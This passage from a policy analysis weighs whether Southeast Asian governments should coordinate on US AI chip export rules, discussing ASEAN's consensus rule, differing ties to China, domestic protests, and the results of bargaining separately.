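Competition could also make countries stricter. If American officials issued licences faster to data centres that checked their tenants, investors who needed new chips would prefer countries with good checks. Governments would then have a reason to tighten their rules even without an agreement between them. As of early December, the US government had not published any such offer.

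#### ASEAN's consensus rule

ASEAN decides by consultation and consensus, so any of its eleven members can block a decision. If each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing to a chip standard, all eleven would agree only 31% of the time. The four listed countries would all agree 66% of the time. Some members also have little reason to care about a chip standard. When the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, Cambodia and Myanmar were under American arms embargoes and could expect almost no advanced chips.

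This is a good reason not to wait for ASEAN, but a weak reason not to form a smaller group. ASEAN's charter lets some members go ahead with economic commitments before others if all members agree, and four governments can sign a memorandum outside ASEAN without anyone else's approval. Singapore took over as chair after the Manila summit, so it can put chips on the agenda, though it can't overrule a member that objects.

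#### Different ties to China

The governments would also disagree about how the Chinese government would see a joint measure. In a 2026 survey by the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute, a research centre in Singapore, 76.8% of Philippine respondents said they would choose the United States over China if forced to choose. In Singapore, 66.3% said they would choose China, up from 47.1% a year earlier. Simanjuntak attributes the Singaporean result largely to trade. Yet Singapore joined Pax Silica before the Philippines did, so opinion surveys don't predict a government's choices very well.

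China's reaction to the San Francisco Declaration suggests how it might respond to regional coordination. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accuses the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain, but this is criticism rather than retaliation. A common Southeast Asian rule that named no country might attract less criticism, and China would have more to lose by punishing four neighbours than one.

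Joining US-led groups can also be unpopular at home. Protesters in Manila demonstrated against Pax Silica in June, and *Trump arrives to protests in the Philippines* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports more anger over it when Trump visited in November.

#### Better terms alone

A government may also get a better deal by negotiating alone. Simanjuntak writes that most of Southeast Asia sees separate deals as the more rational choice, because they bring investment and market access without formal alignment. She thinks a united bloc could win concessions such as advance notice before Washington restricts access to leading AI models, but she considers that unlikely. The Philippines and Indonesia produce most of ASEAN's critical minerals, so they would add the most to a joint negotiation but also have the strongest reason to bargain separately. Singapore is in a similar position on chips. It has its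 own talks on "trusted access", and bringing in its neighbours might only slow them down.

Separate bargaining has had less encouraging results so far. Malaysia and Indonesia had trade agreements with the United States before November 2026, and Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, but BIS still put all three on the list. Thailand signed its trade statement the day after the announcement and got no published exemption. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia did better bargaining alone, but they had much more to offer.

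Southeast Asian governments haven't tried bargaining over chips as a bloc, so we can't tell whether they would have done better that way. If Singapore reaches an agreement with Washington first, it will have less reason to join a common position. Its neighbours could still ask for the same terms if Singapore and Washington publish them.
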